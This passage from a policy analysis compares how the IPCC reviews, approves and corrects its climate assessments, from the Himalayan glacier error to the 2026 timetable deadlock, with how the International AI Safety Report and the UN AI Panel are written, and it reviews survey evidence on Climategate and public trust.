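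The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for neglecting the comments and the review editors for letting them. It also faulted the authors for not evaluating the WWF report properly, which was probably the decisive failure. Fowler's papers would have justified a more cautious sentence, but they covered only part of the region. An author who traced the reference would have found no study behind the date. The IPCC's rules already required authors to check such sources.

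In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper that questioned whether the glaciers were retreating unusually fast, and Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) conceded that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates". It stood by its broader conclusion, which did not depend on the date, that glaciers would lose mass and that this would reduce water supplies. But the statement did not mention 2035 or offer a better estimate. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) was more informative, stating plainly that warming was affecting the glaciers but would not destroy them in 25 years.

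Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* notes that the error was in one paragraph of a report more than 900 pages long. That is a fair defence only if the rest of the report is sound, which somebody had to check.

### The Dutch audit

The same report also put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level. The correct figure was 26%, with another 29% at risk of flooding from rivers. According to Insurance Journal (2010), the Dutch environment ministry requested a review after the IPCC admitted both errors. PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, did the review, although it had supplied the incorrect 55% figure.

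PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) examined the report's eight regional chapters and 32 statements on regional impacts. IPCC authors supplied information but did not help prepare the review, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The auditors found no errors that would undermine the main conclusions, but they found that IPCC authors had not always explained how they reached their judgements. They told the IPCC to invest more in quality control.

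PBL also observed that the summary focused on the most important harms. Governments had agreed to this approach, which is reasonable in a warning about risks, but a reader may mistake a list of harms for a balanced account. PBL advised the IPCC to summarise the full range of effects next time and to add an analysis of worst cases. The first change would probably make the outlook seem milder and the second more alarming, so the advice favoured neither side in the climate dispute.

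The agency later turned its audit into a general method for judging assessments. *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013) lists expert judgement that is not transparent enough among the most common weaknesses. Checking the references would not fix this, because a reader can look up every source and still not know why the authors trusted some more than others.

### The InterAcademy Council's review

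The UN Secretary-General and Pachauri requested the wider review in March 2010. The InterAcademy Council gave the job to twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They had about four months and a $950,000 contract to examine the IPCC's procedures rather than climate science. They questioned IPCC officials and heard critics, including the climatologists John Christy and Hans von Storch. More than 400 people contributed in interviews or in writing, many by answering a public questionnaire.

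Twelve outsiders reviewed the committee's draft, including Brian Hoskins, who had been a review editor for Jones's chapter in 2007. He was an odd choice, since the committee was criticising how review editors had done their work, but he was only one of the twelve and did not see the final version.

The committee thought the process had worked well overall. It still wanted substantial changes, and the IPCC accepted some more fully than others:

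| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An executive committee to act between plenary sessions, with three independent members | Created, but with only the IPCC's own office-holders as full members |
| An elected executive director | Not adopted; the IPCC still has a secretary |
| Detailed replies to the main review comments, brief ones to the rest and none on matters of style | Authors must still answer every comment |
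| Stricter rules on grey literature, with a flag on each such source | Stricter rules, but no flag |
| More consistent language about uncertainty | New guidance for authors |
| A conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted in 2011 |

Leclerc, in *Procedures*, writes that the IPCC adopted many of the recommendations, some of them immediately. Edwards goes too far by saying that the IPCC adopted the changes and mentioning no exceptions. The exception that matters most for the glacier case is the missing flag on sources that were not peer-reviewed. The old rules required this flag, though authors seldom complied, and the new rules put all sources in the reference list without it.

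Governments also considered anonymous review when they met in Kampala (IPCC 2011). Authors still see reviewers' names, and Edwards suspects that they give more weight to comments from senior scientists.

### How the IPCC corrects a mistake

The IPCC had no agreed procedure for correcting a published report when the glacier story broke. In May 2011 it adopted one, which is an annex to its rules. Anyone can report a suspected error by email. The current leaders of the working group decide whether to act and, if so, consult the chapter's original authors. If the authors agree they were wrong, they normally draft a correction, the working group's leaders approve it, and the IPCC posts it online.

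If the authors disagree, they explain why in writing. The leaders then have two months to appoint a small review group, which has two months to report. If the group finds an error and the authors still object, the IPCC's chair has another two months to appoint at least three independent experts, who have two months to reach a view. These deadlines alone add up to eight months. An unresolved dispute ends in a published "contested erratum".

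Leclerc thinks the protocol may be too complicated to work well, and points out that the IPCC needed diagrams to explain it. But the complexity protects authors from having to retract a sound finding under political pressure. A simpler remedy for the delay would be to post a notice beside the disputed passage as soon as the leaders decide the complaint deserves an answer.

The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. It excludes new research and differences of opinion. The glacier claim would have qualified for correction, but a sound estimate that later data overturned would stay in the report until the next assessment.

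### Words for probability

Some of the weakest statements in the 2007 report were wrong mainly about how sure anyone could be. The IPCC uses calibrated language to prevent this, giving each word a fixed meaning. In 2007 its authors used these terms for the probability of an event or outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Extremely likely | Over 95% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
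| Likely | Over 66% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | Under 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

The likelihood categories overlap, so an event with a probability of 55% is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". A separate scale rated confidence that a finding was correct. "Very high confidence" meant at least nine chances in ten, "high" about eight, "medium" about five, "low" about two, and "very low" less than one in ten. A third scale described, without numbers, the amount of evidence and how much experts agreed. Each working group relied mainly on a different scale.

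The InterAcademy Council doubted that anyone needed numerical scales for both likelihood and confidence. Two fair dice will both show six about 3% of the time, so a double six is "extremely unlikely", and adding "with very high confidence" tells the reader nothing more because everyone knows how dice work. But someone asked about a coin that may be bent would put the chance of heads at 50%, and might change that estimate completely after ten tosses. A government should know how firm a probability is. Since the review, the IPCC has kept both ideas but no longer attaches numbers to confidence. Authors now judge it from the evidence and the agreement among experts.

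The committee criticized Working Group II more strongly. The group had "high confidence", meaning about an eight in ten chance of being right, that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". It based this on only a few unpublished studies, which was far too little evidence for that level of confidence. The words "up to" also made the claim almost impossible to refute, since a fall of 1% would satisfy it. The group had "very high confidence" that some future effects of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. This is probably true, but too vague for a minister to act on. The InterAcademy Council advised giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence behind them, and explaining where each number came from.

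Readers may misunderstand even a careful author. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The volunteers' estimates were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones, in many cases even with the IPCC's table in front of them. The researchers later found the same bias towards 50% in 24 countries. In an earlier experiment, Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that the seriousness of an event also affected the words students used for its probability.

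Budescu's volunteers understood the IPCC's probability terms better when the number appeared in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (more than 90%)". The InterAcademy Council recommended this format, which adds only a few characters. The IPCC still explains most of its terms in a footnote, where few readers will look.

### Whether climate assessments are too cautious

Historians and climate scientists have argued that IPCC authors tend to understate danger. They cite the 2007 sea-level projection, which left out faster sliding of the ice sheets, and Arctic sea ice, which shrank faster than most models had predicted. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues reported that the sea had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with an IPCC best estimate of 2.0.

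The way groups reach agreement could explain some of this. The InterAcademy Council cites studies in which informal discussion, especially when it aimed at consensus, gave less weight to extreme outcomes than formal interviews with each expert did. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of a damaging rise in sea level at 5% and the other two put it at 40%. A group that adopts the majority view will report 5%, but the average is 12%. The town with the sea wall, whose threshold was 10%, would build at 12% but not at 5%. The average isn't necessarily right either, so the experts should publish all ten answers.

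The case for a general bias toward caution is weaker. It rests partly on examples that people noticed because the authors had been too cautious, and there are examples of the opposite. In the 2013 assessment, 111 of 114 model runs showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than was measured. The glacier and African harvest claims also overstated the danger. Authors seem to have been too cautious about ice and sea level, where they left out what they could not model, and too bold about some regional effects, where they had few good studies. Telling every author to sound more alarmed, or less, would fix one problem and worsen the other.

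### Review in the AI reports

The second International AI Safety Report had a shorter and more private review. According to Bengio and colleagues, specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the government nominees, the senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society. The reviewers included 30 civil-society and research organisations and 18 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers adopted suggestions "where appropriate". The report lists no review editor among its contributors.

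Companies should see the draft, since they can correct mistakes about their own models. But the secretariat does not appear to publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether a company asked the writers to soften a passage about its safeguards, or whether the writers agreed. At least five of the other reviewing organisations, including the Alan Turing Institute and the French non-profit SaferAI, also employed a member of the writing team. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and the colleagues may have read different chapters, which readers could check if the comments were published.

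The AI report labels its sources better than the IPCC does. An asterisk in the references marks work by AI companies. In a table of language systems, 11 of the 12 references have one, because the companies that build the models write most of the documents about them. The asterisk tells readers that a source comes from a company with an interest in the results, and a second mark could show whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test.

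AI risk reports have to rely on preprints, papers posted before a journal has reviewed them, when a model may be obsolete by the time a journal accepts a paper about it. Report writers then have to do some of the checking themselves. The glacier case suggests starting by tracing any striking number back to the people who measured it.

An IPCC review would not fit the AI timetable. Its two eight-week rounds would take longer than the UN AI Panel had between its first in-person meeting and its preliminary report. The IPCC has a quicker format, the technical paper, but permits it only for material from its existing reports. Experts and governments review a technical paper together in a single round that can last four weeks, and governments then review it once more. The UN's biodiversity panel, which copied many of the IPCC's rules, also has a fast-track procedure. A four-week review with two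 named review editors would have delayed the UN AI Panel's September brief until late October. That delay would have been reasonable for a brief about an accident that journalists were already describing as proof that safeguards were failing.

### Confidence and forecasts about AI

Bengio and colleagues do not appear to define their probability words. They write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and also that adoption in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is "likely" below 10%. The first claim is a forecast, and the second estimates something people could measure now. Readers cannot tell whether either claim has a probability of 60% or 95%. The writers could adopt the IPCC's table and print the numbers in the text.

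AI risk reports would often have no defensible number to print for the most serious risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts compared ways of estimating such risks. Nuclear engineers can break an accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve and a pump that does not start, estimate the chance of each, and combine them. This works when people can list the important failures in advance. General-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to make such a list, and experts have not agreed on a substitute method. European rules call for developers to use "state of the art" methods but do not specify any.

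One of the two approaches the workshop compared uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one event changes the probability of the next. For example, an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack has to find a weakness before exploiting it. Researchers estimate the chance of each step given the one before, then revise the estimates as new tests and incidents come in. The method makes assumptions visible, but somebody still has to supply the first estimates, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge experts find difficult. Until the methods improve, an assessment would do better to describe the evidence for a catastrophe and the extent of disagreement than to call it "unlikely".

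Forecasts of capabilities are easier to test. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to accelerating progress. They write in the executive summary that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. No outcome could prove that sentence wrong, and the IPCC's statement about Europe has the same defect.

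The IPCC also presents scenarios without saying which is most likely. This makes sense because future emissions depend largely on what governments decide, and the scenarios show them the consequences. The pace of AI progress also depends on policy, but it depends on technical facts outside governments' control too, such as whether larger models keep improving. Experts can reasonably assign probabilities to those. If the report had given each scenario a probability, readers could check in 2030 how good the experts' judgement had been.

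### A claim that went out of date

The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The evidence dated from before December 2025. If the length of task was tripling every year, the half-hour figure was already about a fifth too low when the report came out on 3 February.

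By December, ten months after publication, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An eight-hour day is 16 times as long as the report's half hour, and extending the report's own trend would have given only about an hour and a half. The comparison is rough because "often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. A minister who read the latest edition that month would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do.

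The writers had not made a mistake, so a procedure like the IPCC's error protocol would not have helped. AI assessments need separate procedures for correcting errors and replacing outdated findings. Neither AI body appears to have published either procedure, though the safety report's Key Updates partly served the second purpose in 2025. The reports' web pages could list the main claims about capabilities, each with the date of the evidence, the model and the success rate in the test. The secretariat could then mark a claim as superseded within days of a better result and leave the full explanation to the next edition.

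## Approving the text: governments line by line, or authors alone

IPCC authors can reject a government's review comment if they explain why. They have much less freedom at the next stage, when government delegates must agree to every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers. Neither AI body gives governments the power to approve its text line by line.

### How delegates approve a summary

An approval session is supposed to take about a week. The co-chairs of the working group put the authors' draft on a screen and go through it sentence by sentence. Delegates propose changes, and the relevant chapter's authors, who are in the room, say whether the evidence supports them. If an argument drags on, the co-chairs send a few delegates and authors away to find wording everyone can accept. Once nobody objects, the chair brings down the gavel and moves on to the next sentence.

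Delegates do not go through the rest of a report this closely. The IPCC's rules distinguish three kinds of agreement:

| Term | What governments agree to | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Each section, but not every line | The longer text of the Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings |
| Acceptance | That the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced | The full reports, including the chapters |

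The summary must be consistent with the chapters, which remain the authors' responsibility. Authors can therefore reject a sentence that their chapter does not support, but they cannot stop governments from deleting a supported one. As a result, the process protects readers from false statements much better than from omissions.

After the session, authors may edit the chapters to match the approved summary, but the rules permit only changes needed for consistency. Critics see these edits as politicians rewriting the science. The IPCC has published lists of the changes, so readers can check them.

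The rules require governments to make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a government that disagrees with a report can have its view recorded. In practice, chairs prefer to keep negotiating, so one stubborn delegation can get a sentence weakened or removed.

The March 2023 session that approved the summary of the sixth assessment's Synthesis Report ran two days over. Quartz reported that Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, and that Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove a sentence, which journalists could quote, saying that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C, but it was willing to leave the statistics in a chart.

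The climate researcher Katharine Mach and three colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries in 2016. They found that, despite the cuts in these stories, the summaries had generally grown during approval, partly because delegates ask authors for explanations.

### The Berlin session of 2014

The best-known deletions came in April 2014, when delegates met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's summary on limiting emissions. Figures in the draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. They showed that upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, had almost caught up with high-income countries in emissions. The two groups each emitted between 18 and 19 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2010. Several developing countries objected to the grouping. Delegates could not agree on an alternative, so they cut the figures and the accompanying text.

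The objectors were thinking about the 1992 climate convention, which listed the developed countries that had to take the lead in cutting emissions. China, Saudi Arabia and Singapore were not on the list, although by 2014 the World Bank classed the last two as high-income. Governments were due to conclude a new agreement in Paris at the end of 2015, and one of their main disputes was whether to keep this division. A chart in an approved IPCC summary would have helped anyone who wanted China to do more.

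The authors disagreed about what had happened. David Victor, a political scientist who had led the report's opening chapter, and two colleagues complained in *Science* that governments had removed information policymakers needed. The three wanted the IPCC to develop better ways to categorise countries.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, was angrier, though about a different part of the summary. He had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation. In an open letter to the working group's co-chairs, he wrote that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the text on that subject, including nearly all the explanations and examples. They cut some sentences because one or two countries disliked them. He suggested renaming the document the "Summary by Policymakers". He thought the process gave the delegates a conflict of interest, because their governments were negotiating the treaty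 the text was about, but he did not blame them for doing their jobs.

Three of the report's other authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, defended the objectors in the same issue of *Science*. They argued that the way authors present data has political implications, and that governments were entitled to notice them.

The deleted figures support them. The upper-middle-income countries had similar total emissions to the high-income ones but about twice as many people, so they emitted about half as much per person. An accurate chart of annual totals draws attention to China, whereas an equally accurate chart of emissions per person, or of everything emitted since 1850, draws attention to the United States.

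That was a good reason to add charts, not to delete them. The 2022 mitigation summary, which governments also approved line by line, showed regional emissions as annual totals, per person and cumulatively since 1850, and delegates in Berlin could have asked for the same.

Stavins's complaint is harder to answer, because governments removed evidence about their own agreements. "Censorship" is still too strong a word for either case. The income figures stayed in the chapters and in the Technical Summary, a longer digest that delegates do not approve line by line. Stavins's full chapter was public too, but most ministers read only the Summary for Policymakers.

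### The deadlock over the next reports

Governments also need consensus to run the IPCC, and since January 2024 they have failed six times to agree when the three working groups should publish their next reports. In earlier cycles they took between seven months and just under two years to set a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments have agreed on only one date, 2029 for the Synthesis Report.

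They disagree about the global stocktake, a review every five years of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The second stocktake ends at a UN climate summit in November 2028. At the IPCC's meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed seven possible timetables to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the dates:

| Option | Working Group I (physical science) | Working Group II (impacts and adaptation) | Working Group III (limiting emissions) | Reports ready before the stocktake ends |
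|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Options 2 and 4 are only four months apart on the last report, but the summit falls in between.

Basu (2026) writes in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that the small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want all three reports in 2028. The Netherlands argued that later reports would be much less relevant to policy. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors at the first stocktake had been able to push back against countries' weak arguments. He fears that governments will turn to less reliable sources if the reports are late. Governments would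 still have good sources, such as the UN's annual reports on the gap between promised and necessary emission cuts.

Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, saying that overlapping reviews would overwhelm small ministries. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's contact for the IPCC, adds that researchers in developing countries need longer to publish, because IPCC authors can assess only work that has appeared by a cut-off date. India told the Addis Ababa meeting that its concerns were about whether those researchers could take part meaningfully, and were "not mechanical or logistical". It also said the IPCC's work goes beyond monitoring particular climate negotiations, as Bomzan reported for the Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to the slower timetable.

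The argument about inclusion has some force, especially the point about publishing. But it is weakened because the least developed countries and small islands, whose delegations are among the smallest, are mostly on the other side. Saudi Arabia and Russia also earn a great deal from oil and gas, so they have little reason to want the summit to have a new report on cutting emissions. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns about who can take part.

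The slower camp did not cause every failure. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that at the Bangkok meeting in March 2026, an IPCC vice-chair proposed a task group to work on the timetable between meetings. Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted the idea, but eleven countries, including France, Chile and the Cook Islands, rejected it. When the chair, Jim Skea, suggested postponing the matter to October, many developing countries objected. The meeting also failed to approve the minutes of the previous three meetings.

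The delay has kept poorer countries out of decisions. A session in Hangzhou in early 2025 overran by more than 30 hours, and many small delegations had to leave before the end, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. Some governments skipped the Bangkok session because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda, but delegates added it on the first day.

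By October the dispute had spread to the budget. The proposed timetables require different meetings in 2027, so some countries opposed budgets that seemed to favour a timetable they disliked. Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session with neither a timetable nor a budget and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on its collapse. The IPCC's staff cannot spend the money they already hold unless governments approve a budget, so much of the work would have stopped at the end of the year.

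Governments resumed the session online in early December. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet and unreliable electricity would make it hard to join, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks reported that early on 4 December delegates agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea described as a "severe compromise". The IPCC said in its press release that work could continue on all the planned reports. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called this "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

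Delegates postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said earlier that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided by the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted the reports to miss the stocktake have largely got their way. They didn't have to persuade anyone, because every decision needs consensus and they could cause a delay by continuing to object.

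If governments cannot reach consensus on a procedural question, the IPCC's rules let them settle it under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes. They already elect the IPCC's leaders by ballot. Before voting on a timetable, delegates would have to agree that it is a procedural question, and a government that lost the vote could retaliate later by holding up a summary. That risk probably explains why governments have put up with three years of failure.

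### The United States and the IPCC

The United States did not attend the Hangzhou session, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered officials to withdraw from the IPCC "as soon as possible". His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), covers 66 organisations and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention, and bars American agencies from taking part in or supporting the IPCC.

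The loss of American support put significant pressure on the IPCC's budget, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Its spending already exceeded its income. Skea was fairly optimistic in the spring, recalling that other countries had stepped in with funding during Trump's first term. Sweden has promised to increase its contribution by 150%.

A later president could probably reverse the decision by sending a delegation, since any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can join the IPCC. Two months after the order, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) still gave the membership as 195 countries. American scientists have not left the IPCC either. An alliance of US universities and research bodies nominates experts in the government's place, according to the American Geophysical Union's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*.

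### Governments and the AI reports

Governments do not vote on the wording of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the 2026 edition and that the government nominees on the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. The nominees could argue against a chart but, unlike the delegates in Berlin, could not block it.

The United States did not endorse the 2026 edition. Bengio told *Time* magazine that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. They gave no public reasons, so the missing endorsement does not show that they disputed any finding. An IPCC delegate who objects to a sentence, by contrast, has to say so in front of the other governments and the authors.

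Governments are even less involved in the UN AI Panel's work once its members are in place. They argued fiercely over their own role, as Oweke described, then settled on what looks like a bargain. They gave up control of the text but kept the power to appoint its authors, and developing countries secured one of the two co-chairs. The founding resolution left open how members should settle disagreements over wording.

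The General Assembly passed that resolution without a vote in August 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate said the panel overreached the UN's mandate and that governing AI was not the UN's business.

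That objection is hard to reconcile with the panel's powers, which let it publish reports but not regulate anyone. The Americans' concern about what might follow was stronger, because the panel presents its findings at a UN meeting on AI governance and sometimes tells governments what to do, as it did in its July report.

### What a government's approval is worth

The best argument for line-by-line approval is that a government cannot easily dispute a sentence its own delegates accepted. Negotiators at a climate summit can then start from an agreed account of the science and argue about who should pay. This is valuable when almost 200 countries have to sign the same treaty.

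This commitment is weaker than it sounds, however, because governments can still distance themselves from a text they have approved. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The American delegation said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. At the UN climate summit two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to note it, though they did not attack its numbers.

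Governments can also act on a report they never approved. Scientists assess the ozone layer every few years for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy it, and no delegates go through their summary line by line. Governments have tightened the treaty several times on the strength of those assessments. Ozone was an easier problem, because a small number of companies made the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Even so, the experience shows that trust in the authors can partly replace government approval.

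Requiring governments to approve AI risk reports line by line would have serious drawbacks at present. The UN AI Panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents about two months after the incident. Under the IPCC's rules, any government that wanted to protect a national company, or disliked the panel, could have tried to delay the brief or have its sharpest sentences removed. Approval would also bring smaller benefits than it does for climate, because governments are not negotiating a comprehensive AI treaty for which they need an agreed text.

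Requiring governments to approve the text also might not bring in the United States, which matters most because most of the leading AI developers are based there. The United States left the IPCC even though it could contest every sentence of every summary. Other governments could approve an AI report without the United States, but their approval would not commit it.

When authors alone approve a report, a minister can dismiss it as the opinion of some professors, and nobody can point to a government delegate who agreed to it. The AI bodies could partly make up for this by giving each government a few weeks to respond in writing and publishing the responses next to the report. A government that disputed a finding would have to give its reasons under its own name, and could not delete the finding.

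## Measuring what scandal and advocacy do to public trust

An assessment that no government has approved depends heavily on readers trusting its authors. In 2009 many scientists feared that the CRU emails had destroyed that trust, and many still avoid talking about policy in case it does similar damage. Researchers have tested both fears with surveys and experiments, mostly in the United States and mostly about climate scientists.

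### What Americans said after the emails

The fullest survey evidence comes from Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues' *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2012). They surveyed 2,164 American adults in October and November 2008, and another 1,001 between 24 December 2009 and early January 2010, five to seven weeks after the emails came out. They also reported some figures from May 2011.

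| Share of American adults who | Autumn 2008 | January 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought global warming was happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Thought people were the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Were somewhat or very worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusted scientists as a source on it | 83% | 74% | 76% |

In the second survey, 29% had heard of the emails, and about a quarter of all adults had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 47% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, 11% said it had made them more certain that it was, and 53% said they now trusted climate scientists less. More than two-thirds believed that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse, an accusation that the inquiries later rejected.

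Roughly one adult in eight (53% of a quarter, or about 13%) said that the story had reduced their trust. That is probably an upper limit on how many people the emails had turned against scientists by then, because some respondents must have already distrusted climate scientists and used the question to say so.

Politics strongly affected how people reacted. Among those who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives said they had lost trust, compared with 9% of liberals. The best single predictor was individualism, which in these surveys means a general dislike of government interference in people's lives. Even after the drop, Americans trusted scientists on global warming far more than they trusted President Obama (51%) or the mainstream news media (36%).

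### Television weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are often the only people in a local newsroom with any scientific training, and 56% of Americans trusted them on global warming. Maibach, Witte and Wilson surveyed members of the forecasters' two main professional associations in January and February 2010 for *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (2011). Of 1,373 forecasters, 571 answered at least some of the questions.

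More than 80% of the forecasters surveyed had heard of the emails. Among those who had followed the story, 42% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and 2% said more certain that it was. Forecasters with professional certificates in meteorology reacted much like those without. Reactions differed more by politics, with 57% of conservatives becoming more doubtful compared with 15% of liberals.

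Even among forecasters who believed in global warming, a quarter said the story about the emails had made them more doubtful. The survey recorded beliefs after the emails came out, so some of the disbelievers may have been believers a few months before.

Forecasters who had followed Climategate rated their trust in the IPCC at an average of 2.2 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.7 among those who had not. But Maibach and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who already distrusted the scientists may have been more eager to follow the story.

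### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Much of the fall in belief came before the emails leaked in November 2009. That October, the Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans saw solid evidence of warming, down from 71% in April 2008. Pew worded its question differently, but the drop was as large as the one in the table, so the emails probably caused little of it. Leiserowitz and colleagues claim only that the scandal "deepened and perhaps solidified" a decline that had already begun. The emails may have done more to reduce trust in scientists, which the team had not measured since 2008.

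Unemployment had also risen with the recession, from 6.6% at the time of the first survey to about 10% at the time of the second, and people who fear losing their jobs tend to worry less about distant problems. That could explain why fewer people were worried about warming, but it is a weaker explanation for why fewer thought it was happening.

Newspaper coverage of global warming had fallen to about a third of its 2007 peak. The climate bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2009 had also made warming a more partisan issue, and Republican voters were probably influenced by politicians who opposed the bill.

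The cold winter is a poor explanation for the decline in the polls. They had begun to fall in spring 2009, November was unusually warm, and the record snowfalls in the American Southeast did not come until December.

The IPCC's glacier error became major news in mid-January 2010, too late to influence the second national survey. But the news came in the middle of the forecasters' survey and could account for some of their distrust of the IPCC.

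Researchers could have separated these causes better by questioning the same people before and after the leak, then comparing those who had heard about it with those who had not. Leiserowitz and colleagues had to compare two different groups surveyed fourteen months apart.

### How long the damage lasted

The public soon lost interest in the emails. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith, two ecologists, studied Google searches for "climategate" in November and December 2009. Kelly (2014), in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*, reports that the number of searches halved every six days. At that rate, the share of the peak that remains after *t* days is

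2^(−*t*/6),

which is about 8% after 22 days. The actual figure was 10%. Searches about the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair, which became news at about the same time, faded at the same rate.

Anderegg and Goldsmith also found that people searched for "global warming hoax" more often in the year before the email and glacier controversies than in the year after. Goldsmith took this to mean that scepticism had not risen in the long term.

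Search data cannot prove what people believe. *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* (Hope, 2014) reports Goldsmith's own warning against reading motives into them. Someone who types "global warming hoax" may be looking for a rebuttal, and someone else may decide in a day that scientists cheat and never search for the subject again. According to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014), the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky later found that sceptical blogs had become more interested in the emails while the public lost interest.

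Surveys are better evidence, and most of them suggest that the damage was limited. Stanford Political Psychology Research Group's *Trust in Scientists* reports that in June 2010 about a third of Americans remembered hearing of Climategate, but 71% of those could not recall any details about the emails. Only 9% of Americans said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. The share of Americans who trusted scientists at least moderately on environmental matters was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. These figures rule out a large and permanent fall in average trust, though trust may have dipped in between.

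It is less clear whether the inquiries repaired the damage. By the May 2011 survey, most of them had cleared the scientists of dishonesty. Belief that warming was happening had recovered half of its earlier decline, but trust in scientists had risen by only two points, which could be chance. None of these surveys appears to have asked whether people had heard the verdicts.

In December 2012 an Associated Press poll found that 78% of Americans believed temperatures were rising. Belief had increased most among the roughly 30% who had little trust in what scientists said about the environment, according to Legal Planet's *Attitudes toward climate change and environmental science* (2012). Those people still distrusted scientists, so the Climategate inquiries are unlikely to have changed their minds. That year's storms and drought may have had more influence.

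Average trust can also hold steady while many people remain deeply suspicious. *There is not one public*, a study of how different groups of Americans see scientists, cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 32% thought that the best available science influenced climate researchers' findings most of the time. Nobody has shown how much of that suspicion dates from 2009. The evidence suggests that the emails gave a minority of Americans, most of them conservatives, another reason to distrust climate scientists. Early predictions that the emails would be the "final nail in the coffin" for climate science, which Raman and Pearce (2020) recall in *Learning the lessons of Climategate*, proved wrong.

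### Whether advocacy costs a scientist credibility

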